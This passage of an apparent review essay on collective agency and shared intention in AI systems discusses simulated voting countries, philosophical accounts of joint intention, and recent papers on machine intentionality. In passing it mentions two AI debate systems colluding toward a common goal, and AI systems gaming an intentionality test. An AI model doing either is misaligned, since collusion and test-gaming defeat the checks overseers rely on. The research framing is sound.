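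The theory also allows for degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. The baseline prediction was always that pollution would stay at its level from before the change.

| How the country decides | Error when treated as one agent | Baseline error |
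|---|---|---|
| Payments encourage citizens to report their preferences truthfully, and the country maximises their total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first two kinds of country behaved much like single agents, but the countries with random dictators did not.

If the members act from habit, so that their policies never respond to changes elsewhere, the group can't be a non-trivial agent, provided the simpler model doesn't merge different inputs to its decision. Two players who would go clockwise whatever happened would therefore not form such an agent, however smoothly they passed each other.

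Collective agency is weaker than joint intention. Citizens can vote without intending to act together, and an actor-critic system has no members who could owe each other anything. Pricing algorithms could also qualify as a collective agent if they responded to every change as a monopolist would. The theory describes agents already at equilibrium, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't naturally cover how agents learn to get there. It can therefore be used to test whether a pair at equilibrium acts as one agent, but not to explain how the pair's norm arose. The researchers hope to use it to detect unintended "super-agents", for example when two AI systems that are supposed to expose each other's errors in a debate start pursuing a common goal instead.

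### Can artificial agents share intentions?

In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) distinguishes three ways to explain what is shared. A single mental state might have several subjects, as siblings share a parent. The people involved might form a larger subject that has the intention. Or the shared intention might reduce to states of the individuals. The causal theory is closest to the larger-subject explanation, though it requires only that the group behave like one subject. The Imagined We is closer to a reduction, because its group-agent exists only in each hunter's model.

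On a functional view, agents have joint intentions if their internal states play the role that joint intentions play in people. Asarnow's argument supports this view, although it is about small children and animals. Intentions in Bratman's sense require the ability to make long-term plans, but Asarnow describes simpler creatures that have only beliefs and desires, including desires about each other's minds. When two of them walk together, each most wants them both to walk, to do so because they want to, and to continue only if the other does. Each also wants to respond to the other and to avoid thwarting what the other most wants. All this is common knowledge between them.

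Asarnow argues that if these desires remain stable and the creatures act on them, they share agency as fully as two friends who meet by chance and walk a few blocks together. The creatures could not, however, plan a party. One worry is that desires are less stable than intentions. Asarnow considers adding volitions, which are intentions to act now or very soon. Rationality ties these volitions to the creature's desires and beliefs.

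The 2016 planner nearly meets this standard. It helps its partner, responds to the partner's moves and, with tit-for-tat, stops cooperating when the partner does. But it has no preference for a willing partner, because its group utility counts only goals reached and steps taken. If the rules allowed Blue to drag Yellow to the goal, the planner would value that as highly as Yellow walking there, as long as both took the same number of steps.

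Definitions based on function can also be too broad. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between an agent that uses its knowledge of others' intentions to bring about an event and a group that "cooperatively intends" that event. HOP is an agent of the first kind. The group definition requires that carrying out the members' intentions brings about the event. Searle's picnickers seem to meet this condition if the event is all of them ending up under the shelter, so the definition needs a further condition to distinguish them from the dancers.

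Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test of intention-like behaviour in single AI systems. Evaluators would score purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence from 0 to 4 and take the average. A system that averaged 3 would be at the second-highest of five levels and might need closer oversight. Nobody has yet validated the test, and Chiappetta and Mahari warn that systems might game it. None of the scores concerns a partner, so two systems could both get top marks while ignoring each other. A test of joint intention would also have to measure mutual responsiveness and the other conditions drawn from Bratman and Gilbert.

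Other writers think that function is not enough. *Acting with AI* (2026) uses Bratman's conditions to analyse who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. It holds that current systems do not form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. According to the paper, they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which can lead to harm when a user relies on a shared plan that the system is not following. It cites a 2004 paper, written long before language models, for its claim about what AI systems lack. The evidence on broken promises fits the claim about commitments better than the claim about we-intentions, which depends on what a we-intention requires.

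Chater's scepticism in *How could we make a social robot?* also rests partly on old evidence, such as GPT-3's answer that the sun has one eye, which is no guide to current models. The paper's argument that communicating involves taking on commitments to a partner doesn't depend on such mistakes, so better answers to trivia questions don't refute it.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggest in *Quasi-Sociality* that some interactions with machines are more than tool use but not fully social. They call these joint actions asymmetric. A person hunting alongside an Imagined We agent fits this description. The agent infers the team's target and adjusts to the person's moves, but only the person can feel let down if the other leaves the chase. If two such agents hunted together, neither could feel let down. They could still have a joint intention in the sense of team reasoning, and perhaps in Asarnow's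 sense if they also wanted each other to take part willingly. They could have one in Gilbert's sense only if they could hold each other to the hunt.
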